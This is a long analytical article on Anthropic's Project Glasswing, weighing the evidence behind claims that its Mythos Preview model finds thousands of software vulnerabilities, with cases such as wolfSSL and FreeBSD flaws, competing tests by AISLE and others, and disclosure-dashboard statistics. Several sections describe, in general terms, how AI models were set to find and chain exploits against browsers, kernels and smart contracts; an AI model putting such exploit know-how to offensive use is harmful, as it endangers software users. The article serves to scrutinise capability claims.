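# Public reports on AI-found software vulnerabilities: what they must contain to be credible, and whether the law should require it

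## The promise, the doubts and the basic terms

Companies that develop AI models have begun to announce how many security flaws their models find in widely used software. Such an announcement is a capability claim, a public statement by a developer about what its model can do. Outsiders have trouble checking it, because whoever finds a serious flaw normally keeps the details secret until a fix exists. Some developers have therefore promised to report publicly on the results later. Much of the dispute over what such a report must contain concerns Project Glasswing, a programme launched on 7 April 2026 by Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models. The history of a single flaw illustrates nearly all the security terms used in the dispute.

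### One flaw, from discovery to published fix

A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets someone break a security rule the software should enforce. Most bugs are not vulnerabilities. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which govern the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities, treat a weakness as a vulnerability only if an attacker can exploit it to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. This means the attacker can read data, alter data or put a system out of action.

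wolfSSL is an open-source cryptography library, a package of code that other programmers build into their own products. Among its jobs is checking certificates, the signed documents by which a website proves its identity. Anthropic used its model Claude Mythos Preview to search wolfSSL's code and found that this check could let a forged certificate through. Billions of devices use the library, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), and an attacker could have put up a fake bank website that looked perfectly legitimate to visitors. The discovery dates from 26 March 2026, according to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl*, an entry in the company's disclosure ledger, the public table in which it tracks its findings. On that day the flaw was a zero-day: the makers of the software did not know of it.

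A model first produces a candidate, which is a possible vulnerability that nobody has checked. Triage is the process of checking whether the flaw is real, new, and serious enough to report. Anthropic says that its staff or an outside security firm reproduces the problem, reassesses its severity, looks for an existing fix, and then writes a detailed report to the maintainer. The maintainer is the person or team responsible for the software, and in open-source projects is often a volunteer.

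wolfSSL received the report on 26 March and acknowledged it the same day, while the public heard nothing. This is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maintainer privately first and publishes after a fix or a deadline. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), an American body that has long mediated between finders and software makers, sets out the parties in CERT/CC's *Roles in Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. Besides the finder and the vendor they include the deployer, meaning whoever must install the fix. Deployers explain much of the secrecy. A fix protects nobody until they install it, and in open-source software the changed lines of code are there for an attacker to study.

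On 30 March wolfSSL reserved the identifier CVE-2026-5194 for the flaw. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the public catalogue, and its identifiers let people be sure they are discussing the same flaw. An organisation authorised to assign them is a CVE Numbering Authority, or CNA. Many CNAs, including wolfSSL, are suppliers that number the flaws in their own products, so wolfSSL, not Anthropic, put this flaw into the catalogue.

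wolfSSL released the fix in version 5.9.1 on 8 April, thirteen days after the report. It thanked Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic in the release notes, which Openwall (2026) shared. The public CVE record appeared a day later. In it, wolfSSL (2026) listed the affected versions, linked to the code change and rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, which counts as critical.

That score follows the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard that the non-profit FIRST owns and manages, according to the American government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). The scorer answers a fixed set of questions, and the answers determine the score. wolfSSL answered, among other things, that an attacker could work over a network, that the attack was not complex, and that the victim would not have to do anything. The score of 9.3 measures how bad an attack would be, not whether anyone is attacking.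 In April the American cybersecurity agency CISA added a note to the same record listing exploitation as "none".

The flaw has a second identifier, GHSA-f5h9-5q52-qrx7, according to vuln.today's *Wolfssl CVE-2026-5194* (2026). GitHub, which hosts a large share of the world's open-source code, assigns a GHSA number to each advisory in its security database. It reviews some advisories for validity but imports others automatically from the NVD without checking them. A reader can therefore learn little from a GHSA number alone about who has examined the flaw.

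None of these notices lets a reader reproduce the flaw. To do that, a reader needs either a proof of concept, which CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* describes as an actual example of how to attack the flaw, or reproduction steps, which give the version to install, the set-up, the input and the expected result. Anthropic published its technical report on the wolfSSL flaw, with a list of steps, on 2 June, 55 days after the fix. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* says such a wait is meant to give users time to install the fix before detailed attack information becomes public.

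### The claim of 7 April 2026

If Anthropic is right, the wolfSSL flaw was one of thousands. In the launch announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company wrote that in a few weeks it had used Mythos Preview to identify thousands of zero-days, many of them critical, with some in every major operating system and every major web browser. It described three, all of which the maintainers had by then fixed:

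- a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it;
- a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem;
- a chain of flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most of the world's servers, that took an ordinary user to full control of the machine.

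Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) described a simple method in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, a technical post published the same day. They put a program and its source code in an isolated container and gave the model a paragraph essentially asking it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, identified a possible vulnerability and ran the program to test it, repeating these steps as needed. It then reported either that it had found no bug or that it had found one, with a proof of concept and reproduction steps. Another copy of the model read each report and filtered out the trivial ones. The method therefore already requires reproduction steps, but outsiders don't have access to them.

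They lacked it almost completely in April. Carlini and colleagues wrote that over 99% of the vulnerabilities had no patch yet and that describing them would have been irresponsible. They conceded that this "makes some of our claims difficult to verify". As a stopgap, they published hash commitments for some of the findings. A hash commitment is a fingerprint of a secret document that lets readers check, once the document is published, that nobody has altered it in the meantime.

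Anthropic also declined to put Mythos Preview on general sale. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that, in internal testing, the company was most concerned that the model could go beyond finding vulnerabilities, turning them into working attack components and joining those into complete attacks. Carlini and colleagues had asked an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to build exploits (programs that make use of a flaw) from vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in the same experiment. Carlini and colleagues expected such models to favour defenders in the long run but feared that attackers might gain first, so they wanted defenders to have a head start.

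Anthropic therefore gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Because of this restriction, outsiders could neither see most of the findings nor run the model to look for them again. Anthropic has since widened access, announcing on 6 October 2026 three tiers for security professionals who qualify, with newer Mythos models included.

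### Who acts on the claim

Security departments have to decide whether to pay for the model, which launched at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a fragment of text, often a short word). Maintainers have to spend hours dealing with bug reports. Anthropic reports that they are flooded with low-quality AI-generated ones, that several said they were severely short of capacity, and that some asked the company to send its findings more slowly. Maintainers with good reason to trust one source can read its reports first.

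Investors also have a financial interest in the claim. The security analyst Davi Ottenheimer (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos & Project Glasswing* that Anthropic filed confidentially on 1 June for a stock-market flotation, after a funding round that valued it at close to a trillion dollars. He adds that its investors include Google, Nvidia and Cisco, which were trying out the model. Several of the organisations best placed to vouch for the claim would therefore profit if people believed it, though that doesn't make it false.

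Governments acted before any full report existed. The US Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the Bank of England and the European Central Bank took part in coordinated monitoring of Mythos, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*. The Pentagon confirmed that it was using the model to find and patch flaws in government systems, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*, while lawmakers in Washington worried that limits on disclosure would hold back defenders elsewhere.

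### The promise, and what the critics asked for

The launch announcement contained a commitment with a date. Anthropic undertook to report publicly "within 90 days" on what it had learned, and on the vulnerabilities fixed and improvements made "that can be disclosed". Ninety days from 7 April ended on 6 July 2026. (Whether Anthropic kept the promise is a separate question, with its own evidence.)

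The wording commits Anthropic to a deadline and a subject, but not to a list of CVE identifiers, reproduction steps or an outside check. The phrase "that can be disclosed" also lets Anthropic choose what to include. Some such reservation was unavoidable, since a flaw reported to a maintainer in June could properly still be secret in early July. But readers of the report could not easily tell whether an item had been left out for safety or because it was embarrassing.

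Ottenheimer tried to set the standard in advance. His brief to company boards, dated 8 June, told them to treat 6 July as a checkpoint and to put off any decision based on the claim until then. "A report with a verified CVE list and reproduction steps would substantiate the claim," he wrote. In his view, a report that repeated model-graded headline figures without independent verification would confirm that the claim lacked support. He also advised buyers to ask every vendor of AI security tools for the same evidence.

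Ottenheimer used "model-graded" to mean totals that rest on the model's judgement of its own output. In its update of 22 May, Anthropic had reported that Mythos Preview had found 23,019 vulnerabilities in open-source projects, by the model's own estimate. People had assessed 1,752 of them. Ottenheimer compared the total with 75 fixes, which makes the record look worse than it was. The 75 came out of 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had so far reported to maintainers, who could not be expected to fix flaws they had not been told about. His complaint about missing reproduction steps was better founded, but also overstated. He wrote that "Nothing is reproducible," citing the lack of such steps in the launch post, the model's system card (its technical documentation) and the May update. The ledger entry for wolfSSL, public since 2 June, did contain some, although without a ready-made test file.

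Ottenheimer's demand for a verified list with reproduction steps also addresses only one of his doubts. Such a list would show that the flaws exist, but not that only Mythos Preview could have found them. Much of the brief argues that other teams got the same showcase findings from cheaper, publicly available models. That matters to buyers because, by Ottenheimer's estimate, Anthropic is asking them to pay five times the price of its public Opus model.

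In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, published the same day, the well-known security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) welcomed the discoveries but found it odd that so few of the flaws had patches, and thought there was "something fishy about the data". He considered it a big problem that Anthropic withheld the details and in effect asked for trust. He also stated flatly that Mythos is no better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. A reader, Chris Drake, objected in the comments that Schneier could not know that either without the unreleased data. Drake was right, at least if Schneier had no other evidence, because the missing data left Schneier's claim as unproven as Anthropic's.

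In the May update, Anthropic wrote that it could not yet fully describe its partners' findings "without putting end users at risk", and that it would give much more detail once users had widely installed the patches. This reason is hard to fault for a flaw that still has no patch, and Anthropic acted on it in the wolfSSL case, where the fix came in April and the technical account in June. But the reason stops applying to each flaw once the fix has reached users. It also doesn't justify withholding facts that would not help an attacker. For instance, six outside firms had assessed most of the 1,752 candidates and Anthropic's own staff had assessed "a small number", but the update did not say how many.

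## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

The claim has several parts, so Anthropic and its critics often argue about different ones. A developer who announces that its model finds thousands of serious flaws is claiming that the flaws exist, that nobody had reported them, that they are serious, that attackers could use them, and that the model did the work rather than its operators. Anthropic added that Mythos Preview does this better than earlier models and that Project Glasswing would make software safer. Each part needs its own evidence because any of them could be false while the others are true.

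| Part of the claim | Evidence it needs | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The flaws are real | Outsiders trigger them in the stated version, or maintainers confirm them | Many flaws in a random sample fail to reproduce |
| They are new | Maintainers had no earlier report, and public records show none | An earlier report or fix for the same flaw in the same software |
| They are serious | Severity scores from maintainers or independent reviewers, with the reasons and the scoring version | Reviewers lower many scores, or the attacks need rare settings |
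| Attackers could exploit them | Working exploits against normal installations with the defences on | The exploits work only with the defences off |
| The model needed no steering | A full log of prompts, tools and human choices | The log shows that people supplied hints or repaired the exploit |
| It beats other models on results or cost | A comparison on the same targets that counts false alarms and review time | Another model finds as much for the same money |
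| Software became safer | Users have installed the fixes, sooner than they otherwise would have | Flaws stay open, or attackers get to them first |

A single counterexample is weak evidence against a claim about thousands of findings, so most of these tests need a random sample drawn by someone other than the developer. A working exploit proves that a vulnerability is exploitable, but a failed attempt may only mean that the attacker lacked skill.

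### What "thousands" rested on at launch

In April, Carlini and colleagues wrote that they had identified thousands more flaws of high or critical severity. The model had assigned those ratings, and they said they could not be certain the ratings were right. In support, they cited a manual review of 198 reports, in which contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating 89% of the time and came within one level 98% of the time. They reasoned that if the remaining reports were similar, there would be over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more high-severity ones.

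The main weakness of the 198-report sample is that it was probably not random, because Carlini and colleagues sent the most severe bugs to the human reviewers. Agreement on those bugs is weaker evidence about the less severe reports. The agreement would also count for more if the contractors had rated each report before seeing the model's rating. Jon Martindale put the small number in the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch*, but sample size is a lesser problem. A random sample of 198 would put the agreement rate within about five percentage points of the true figure, whether there were two thousand reports or twenty thousand.

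*Anthropic, Mythos, and the Dark Reality No One Is Talking About* (jericho.blog, 2026), by a blogger with long experience of cataloguing vulnerabilities, objects instead that Anthropic had not named the scoring system behind its ratings. The choice of system matters because a flaw that scores 5.0 (medium) under version 2 of CVSS may score 9.8 (critical) under version 3. "Within one level" is also a generous standard, since critical and high are only one level apart.

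Agreement on severity still leaves open how many reports describe no real flaw at all. This is easier to settle for some kinds of flaw than for others. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory that it should not touch. A tool called AddressSanitizer detects such errors while the program runs, so false reports rarely survive. When the team sent Firefox 112 bugs found by Opus 4.6, all of them proved real. No comparable tool exists for logic errors, such as a login check that a visitor can bypass, and the team acknowledged that it could not validate those as reliably. A total that mixes the two kinds needs a separate figure for each. (By late May outside firms had judged 1,726 of 1,900 candidates real, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026).)

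Ottenheimer wrote in *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, on his blog flyingpenguin, that the system card's seven pages on cybersecurity contain no count of zero-days, no CVE identifiers and no false-positive rate. He also reported that the word "thousands" appears once in the card's 244 pages and refers to transcripts. He wrongly inferred from this that Anthropic's researchers had not put their names to the headline number its publicists used. Carlini and more than twenty colleagues signed the technical post, which contains both the number and the 198 reviews behind it. Ottenheimer's observation about the card still matters to a buyer, who might reasonably expect the main technical document to support the main public claim.

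### Finding a flaw, exploiting it, and who did the work

Carlini and colleagues distinguished finding flaws from exploiting them more carefully than some of their readers did. They conceded that the FFmpeg flaw was not critical and would be hard to exploit. In the Linux kernel, Mythos Preview found many flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not exploited any of them remotely, because the kernel's layered defences stopped it. It did succeed with attacks that require an existing account on the machine, and in nearly a dozen cases it did so by chaining two to four flaws together. Martindale reported that the remote attacks failed but did not mention these successful ones.

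The figure of 181 Firefox exploits counts successful runs, nearly all of which used the same two bugs. As Ottenheimer explained in the same flyingpenguin post, Anthropic ran Mythos Preview five times on each of 50 crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found. The target was the browser's JavaScript engine in a test harness, without the sandbox that normally contains an attack. The model succeeded in 181 of 250 runs, or 72.4%. According to Ottenheimer, the system card also gives a rate of 4.4% without the two easiest bugs. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about how many different flaws Mythos Preview can exploit. It is still decent evidence that Mythos Preview was better than Opus 4.6 at completing an exploit, because Opus 4.6 had the same two bugs available and failed almost every time. For that reason, Ottenheimer went too far in treating the result as having collapsed.

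Whether the model worked alone depends on when you start counting human help. Carlini and colleagues wrote that it found and exploited a flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system used on many servers, "fully autonomously". They meant that no human took part after the initial request. People had already chosen the target and written the scaffold, the software that runs the model and gives it tools. Within that scaffold, the model rated each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting bugs, and separate copies of the model searched the files, starting with the most promising.

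Carlini later emailed Ottenheimer more detail, which Ottenheimer summarised in flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* (2026). According to the summary, Carlini adapted a Linux scaffold to FreeBSD and started it, and the model found the flaw and ranked it as the most severe. He then pointed the model at a separate scaffold for writing exploits, where it built the attack by itself. If this is accurate, a person acted between the discovery and the exploit, even if only to start another program. The launch post by Carlini and colleagues had instead described one continuous run, with an extra line in the prompt asking for exploits. Ottenheimer also writes that a human chose to aim the model at the vulnerable part of FreeBSD, but his summary of the emails mentions only the choice of FreeBSD as a whole. A published log would show whether a person acted between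 the two stages and whether anyone directed the model to the vulnerable part.

For at least some of the browser attacks, it is undisputed that the model built the initial exploit and Anthropic's staff then worked with it to make the attack more severe. A report can account for such cases by listing the human help for each finding rather than relying on the word "autonomous", which covers too many different cases.

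### The dispute over one FreeBSD flaw

The flaw, CVE-2026-4747, is in code that checks signed requests to FreeBSD's file-sharing server. The code copies part of a request into a memory area that may be too small for it. The excess overwrites neighbouring memory, which an attacker can use to take control of the machine. According to Anthropic's ledger entry for the flaw, *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN · freebsd/freebsd-src*, Anthropic told FreeBSD about it on 19 March 2026, and a patch followed on 25 March.

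Nobody seriously disputes that the flaw is real. The model and the maintainer both rated it high, but the public descriptions differ somewhat on who is exposed. Carlini told FreeBSD that the attack requires a non-standard module. The launch post omitted this condition when it claimed that anyone could take over "a machine running NFS" (the file-sharing service). In *rpcsec_gss*, the note accompanying the fix, the FreeBSD developer markj (2026) wrote that an attacker does not need to authenticate. The CVE text in Lutra Security's *Remote code execution via RPCSEC_GSS packet validation* (2026) says the same at first, but refers to an "authenticated user" when it describes the attack on the kernel. This discrepancy matters because a flaw that anyone on the network can exploit is worse than one that requires an account. Carlini reported a successful test with no account on the target, which supports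 the fix note.

It is harder to establish whether the flaw was new. Ottenheimer argued that it was a known flaw that FreeBSD had failed to fix. By his account, programmers at the University of Michigan wrote the original code in 2000, and both MIT and FreeBSD later used versions of it. MIT fixed its version in 2007, but FreeBSD imported the unfixed code in 2008 and shipped it for more than 17 years. He concluded that the model had the MIT fix in its training data and that the "discovery" was only retrieval.

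If his history is right, it weakens one of Anthropic's arguments. Carlini and colleagues used zero-days because benchmarks made from known flaws cannot easily separate skill from memory. They wrote that a model cannot have found a previously unknown bug by having seen it in training. But a bug can be unknown in FreeBSD even though the fix for a matching bug in other code has been public for nearly two decades. "New" therefore has at least two meanings. The flaw was new to FreeBSD's maintainers, which is what matters to the people running the software, but it may not have been new to the model.

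Ottenheimer's conclusion also goes further than his evidence supports. The training data may well have included a public fix, but that does not show that the model had memorized it or used it. Even if it did, finding the flaw still required noticing that FreeBSD's copy lacked the fix, which apparently nobody had done since 2008. The model's working record might show whether it mentioned MIT's code. A stronger test would be to give the model the same error in new code that resembles neither version.

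It was unclear at first even which model had found the flaw. FreeBSD's advisory credited "Nicholas Carlini using Claude", and Ottenheimer suspected that this meant Opus 4.6 until Carlini confirmed that it was Mythos Preview, after which he corrected himself. In *Two more FreeBSD security fixes out of Anthropic Claude*, the FreeBSD developer cracauer@ could not tell from the credit in later advisories whether Mythos had been involved. An AI developer that wants credit for a particular model needs to record the model's exact version when reporting the flaw.

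### Can cheaper models find the same flaw?

The best-known attempt to repeat the finding came from AISLE, a company that builds a competing system for finding and fixing flaws. Its founder, Stanislav Fort, describes the test in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. He isolated the faulty FreeBSD function, told eight inexpensive models that it processed data from the network, and asked each to assess it in a single call without tools. All eight found the flaw. The smallest used 3.6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw from Anthropic's launch was much harder. Only one of the eight worked out the whole chain of errors, and another assessed the code as secure.

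Critics replied that Fort had told the models where to look. A commenter in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, an online discussion of the test, compared the task to telling a needle from a single straw. The objection to the original experiment is fair, and Fort anticipated much of it by calling his results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in an unaided scan.

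A reader then found a second problem. When given the repaired function, one of the models still reported it as vulnerable. Fort repeated the test with six models, running each three times on both versions. The models found the flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty code, but they also raised a false alarm in 12 of 18 runs on the repaired code. If one function in a thousand contained a serious flaw and the models erred this often everywhere, a search would produce about 670 false alarms for every real flaw. The models should raise fewer false alarms on ordinary code than on a repaired function that closely resembles the faulty one, but the example shows why a perfect detection rate can mean very little.

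In *System Over Model*, Fort used a simple scanner to answer the objection about searching. For each file in a codebase, one call to a cheap model writes a short security briefing, another looks for bugs, and several rounds of sceptical review follow to remove false reports. The model can search the code for text but cannot run it. Fort first gave six models the complete 1,653-line file containing the FreeBSD flaw. They found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs, and wrongly reported it in one of 18 runs on the repaired file. That is a large improvement on the bare function test, but the score doesn't count false reports of other flaws in the file.

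Fort then ran the scanner over the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, using one of OpenAI's cheapest models. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic review. His team examined the top 30 to 40 more closely and reported several to FreeBSD. A maintainer confirmed one bug, which was in the same subsystem as CVE-2026-4747, and FreeBSD's security team began investigating a separate memory error that appeared to be about 26 years old. The computing for the FreeBSD and OpenBSD scans and the model tests cost under $100 in total.

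The kernel scan is the best reply to the needle-and-straw objection, because nobody told the model where to look. Fort argued that since the scanner reads every file, success on one file carries over to the full codebase. But people examined only 30 or 40 of the hundreds of findings, and his published tests don't establish that CVE-2026-4747 would have ranked among them. The $100 also excludes the labour of reviewing the findings, which would probably have cost more than the scan.

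Some of Fort's price comparisons mislead for a similar reason. He compared a model's price per unit of text, $0.20 per million tokens, with the cost of an entire Mythos search, tens of thousands of dollars. Carlini and colleagues had given the relevant figures for OpenBSD. A thousand runs cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, and the run that found the showcase flaw cost under $50. They warned that the smaller figure makes sense only in hindsight, since nobody knows beforehand which run will succeed. The same warning applies to the cost of testing a cheap model on a file already known to contain the flaw.

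Several other teams reported results in the same direction, which Ottenheimer collected in flyingpenguin's *Executive Summary for Claude Mythos Project Glasswing* (2026):

- Niels Provos, who had committed the faulty OpenBSD code in 1998, found that flaw again with his own open-source scaffold. He also found new zero-days, using Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight model GLM 5.1 (open-weight models are ones that anyone can download and run).
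- A researcher who writes as clearbluejar recovered the FreeBSD flaw with two open-weight models on a single consumer graphics card, and credited the scaffold with the hard part.
- Cisco, a Glasswing partner, ran six leading models over 1.8 billion lines of code. In Ottenheimer's reading, its results did not depend on Mythos.

His summary gives no false-positive counts or total costs for any of the three. Provos's new zero-days are the strongest evidence, because no known answer could have guided that part of the search. Cisco's test was by far the largest, but without the number of confirmed flaws per model, it cannot show that the models performed equally well.

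The two main arguments against Anthropic are also in some tension. If Mythos Preview found the FreeBSD flaw because MIT's repair was in its training data, the cheap models may have found it the same way, and their success would then be weak evidence of how they handle unfamiliar code. The bugs that AISLE and Provos found for themselves are better evidence than any number of rediscoveries of CVE-2026-4747.

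Together, these results make it hard to argue that only a restricted model can find old flaws in important software. They do not show that cheap models find as many flaws as restricted ones, or that they need as little human review.

### Where Mythos Preview came out ahead

Most of the controlled evidence for an advantage concerns exploiting flaws. Carlini told Ottenheimer by email that the showcase claim in the FreeBSD case was the exploit, not the detection. Others had matched part of the exploit work too. Three days after FreeBSD's advisory, the security firm Calif had used Opus 4.6 to produce working exploits in about four hours. Carlini and colleagues mentioned this and added that Opus 4.6 had needed human guidance, although Ottenheimer wrote that Anthropic had failed to mention it. The two exploits also differ, since Mythos Preview split its attack over six requests, by Anthropic's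 account, while the 15-round version is evidently Calif's. Fort attributed the 15 requests to Mythos Preview, a mix-up that grahamperrin found in another article about the flaw.

Better comparisons came in May, when Cheng and colleagues reported on two new academic benchmarks. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. A model receives the faulty version and the patch and has up to 300 turns to build an exploit. A program scores the result, so no person or model has to judge it. Over two set-ups with three trials each, Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine with 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did this with any of the flaws in the same scaffold, though one did it with two flaws in a proprietary scaffold.

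ExploitGym is broader, with 898 flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and many open-source projects. Each model gets two hours per flaw. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases (about 17%) and Opus 4.6 in 15 (about 2%). However, the main test switches off some security defences. Each model also runs in the scaffold its developer recommends, so the scores reflect both the scaffold and the model. Anthropic ran its own models on both benchmarks, but the ExploitBench researchers checked the transcripts, so the ExploitBench result is more convincing.

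A third test, SCONE-bench, requires the model to find the flaw as well as exploit it. The targets were 12 smart contracts (programs that control cryptocurrency) that attackers had exploited after the models' training data ended. In simulation, Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12 and took $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model tested. But Anthropic helped to build the benchmark and compared only its own models. With only 12 contracts, the total could also depend largely on one or two valuable ones.

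Evidence about finding flaws in ordinary software is thinner. In an internal test, Carlini and colleagues ran each model once on roughly 7,000 entry points into about a thousand open-source projects. Mythos Preview took complete control of the program in ten cases, while Opus 4.6 achieved nothing more serious than a single mid-level crash. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6, according to Anthropic. However, the two searches covered different releases and may have involved different amounts of effort. Anthropic also quoted the security company XBOW, which called the model a "significant step up over all existing models" on its test of web application attacks.

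AISLE later claimed to match Anthropic on FreeBSD, Anthropic's own showcase system. *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, by Fort, counted three FreeBSD CVEs for each company in the same release cycle. This count can't show which model is better, because it compares the public output of two companies, one of them Fort's own, without accounting for how much either spent or how many findings were still secret. Claims of superiority also become outdated quickly. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models at this level to be widely available within six to twelve months, so a report that claims an advantage should name the rival models and the date of the test.

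### What a fair comparison would report

Fort and Anthropic disagree partly about whether the model or the scaffold is mainly responsible for the results. The obvious test is to run Mythos Preview in AISLE's scanner and the cheaper models in Anthropic's scaffold. If results change mainly with the scaffold, Fort is right that buyers should pay for the system. If they change mainly with the model, Anthropic has grounds for its price.

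All the models should search the same targets with the same tools, and someone with no stake in the result should choose the targets. Some targets should contain confirmed flaws that are still secret, so that the flaws cannot have been in any model's training data. Other targets should contain repaired code and ordinary code with no known flaw, because the FreeBSD results looked perfect until someone tried the repaired version. Reviewers should judge the findings without knowing which model produced them.

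The budget should be a sum of money covering both computing and human review. A fixed number of tokens would penalise cheap models, whose main advantage is that they can read far more code for the same price. Leaving out review would favour them, because the cost of checking their false alarms would not be counted. The main result would then be the number of distinct, confirmed flaws of each severity found for a given sum. Counting distinct flaws also avoids the problem with Firefox, where two bugs accounted for nearly all the successes.

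Each model should be run many times, and the report should give the result of every run, including those that found nothing. Three runs are too few, because a model that detects a flaw only half the time will find it in all three runs one time in eight. Much of the apparent ranking in AISLE's tables could therefore be luck.

Finally, the report should record what people did: who picked the target, what the prompts contained, whether anyone restarted or redirected the model, and how many hours they spent checking its output. Carlini gave some of these details for the FreeBSD flaw in two emails, two weeks after the launch and only because a critic had questioned the credit line.

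## Counting the findings and estimating how many are real

"Thousands" of vulnerabilities can mean anything from possible flaws that a model has flagged but nobody has checked to flaws that maintainers have already fixed. Readers can tell these apart only if the developer gives a separate total for each stage from discovery to repair. Anthropic (2026) does this on a public dashboard for the flaws that Mythos Preview and other Claude models have found in open-source software. The totals below are as of 2 November 2026.

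### The stages and their denominators

The candidate total includes every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability, according to the glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). Anthropic sends some candidates to one of six outside security firms for triage. It sends others to maintainers without that check, for instance when a maintainer asks for everything.

| Stage | Findings | Share | Question the share answers |
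|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | | |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | 16.8% of candidates | How much has anyone outside Anthropic checked? |
| Judged valid | 6,009 | 94.2% of those reviewed | How often was the model right, where firms checked? |
| Reported after review | 1,862 | 31.0% of those judged valid | How much of the confirmed work has reached maintainers? |
| Reported directly | 3,225 | 63.4% of all reports | How many reports skipped the outside check? |
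| Reported in total | 5,087 | 13.4% of candidates | How much of the model's output have maintainers seen? |
| Acknowledged by the maintainer | 3,635 | 71.5% of reports | How often do maintainers respond? |
| Patched | 629 | 12.4% of reports | How much of what maintainers know about have they fixed? |

The repair rate depends heavily on the denominator. Dividing the 629 patches by the 37,966 candidates gives only 1.7%, but nobody had told the maintainers about most of those candidates. Dividing by the 5,087 reports is fairer, though it still combines flaws that maintainers have known about since spring with flaws they heard about the week before. A good report would therefore track the flaws reported each month separately.

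Anthropic's totals give a rough upper limit on the share of its earliest findings that maintainers had fixed by November. It had reported 1,596 findings by 22 May, according to the dashboard text that Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quoted for other security specialists. By November, maintainers had known about all of these for more than five months. Even if all 629 patches were for findings in that batch, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of it. Some of the rest were probably duplicates or false alarms that will never need a patch, so not all of them were neglected. Anthropic's statement in May that a serious bug takes two weeks to patch "on average" should be read with this limit in mind, because the average presumably covers only bugs that already had a patch, 75 out of 530 at the time, and so leaves out the slow ones.

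Progress on checking also looks different depending on how one measures it. The share of candidates that firms had reviewed doubled between May and November, from 8.3% to 16.8%. Over the same period the number they had not reviewed grew from about 21,100 to 31,600, because candidates arrived at about 91 a day and firms reviewed about 27 a day. (Part of the growth may come from a change of scope, since the May dashboard covered Mythos Preview alone.)

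After review, confirmed findings wait in a second queue to be reported. Firms had judged 6,009 findings valid, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of them, and it attributes the backlog to limited capacity. At most 4,147 findings were in this queue, because some of the unreported ones probably turned out to be known already.

### From 1,752 checks to "nearly 3,900" flaws

Anthropic's best-known estimate comes from its update of 22 May. Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 of its 23,019 candidates high or critical, Anthropic reported, and people had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 valid, or 90.6%, and agreed that 1,094 were high or critical, or 62.4%. Anthropic applied the 62.4% to the whole group:

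1,094 ÷ 1,752 × 6,202 ≈ 3,873

Anthropic concluded that the model was on track to have surfaced "nearly 3,900" serious flaws, even if it found nothing more. Anthropic picked the right rate for this estimate. The 90.6% rate would have given about 5,600, but it includes flaws that are valid but minor.

Reviewers had confirmed only 1,094 of the 3,873. The other 2,779 or so were projected onto 4,450 candidates that nobody had checked. If the reviewers had drawn their 1,752 at random, the projection would be quite precise. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share and n is the number checked. That gives 1.4 percentage points for the 90.6% and 2.3 points for the 62.4%. The 2.3 points amount to about 140 flaws either way on the estimate of 3,873.

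But the sample was not random. Carlini and colleagues had written in April that they sent the most severe bugs to human reviewers, and the totals support this. Anthropic (2026) reported on the first version of the dashboard that outside firms had reviewed 1,900 candidates of all severities. Roughly nine in ten of the reviewed candidates were therefore in the high and critical group, although that group was only 27% of all candidates.

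This preference for severe bugs does not by itself bias the estimate of 3,900, because Anthropic projected only within the high and critical group. It does rule out applying the overall rate of 90.8% to all 23,019 candidates, which would give some 20,900 real flaws. The estimate of 3,900 still depends on how Anthropic chose which of the 6,202 to send for checking. If it sent the criticals before the highs, or started with the clearest crashes, a smaller share of the remaining 4,450 would probably be real. Checking more of the promising candidates would shrink the calculated margin of error without removing this bias. A few hundred candidates that an auditor picked at random would give the rate to within about six percentage points, and would be more useful than thousands that Anthropic picked.

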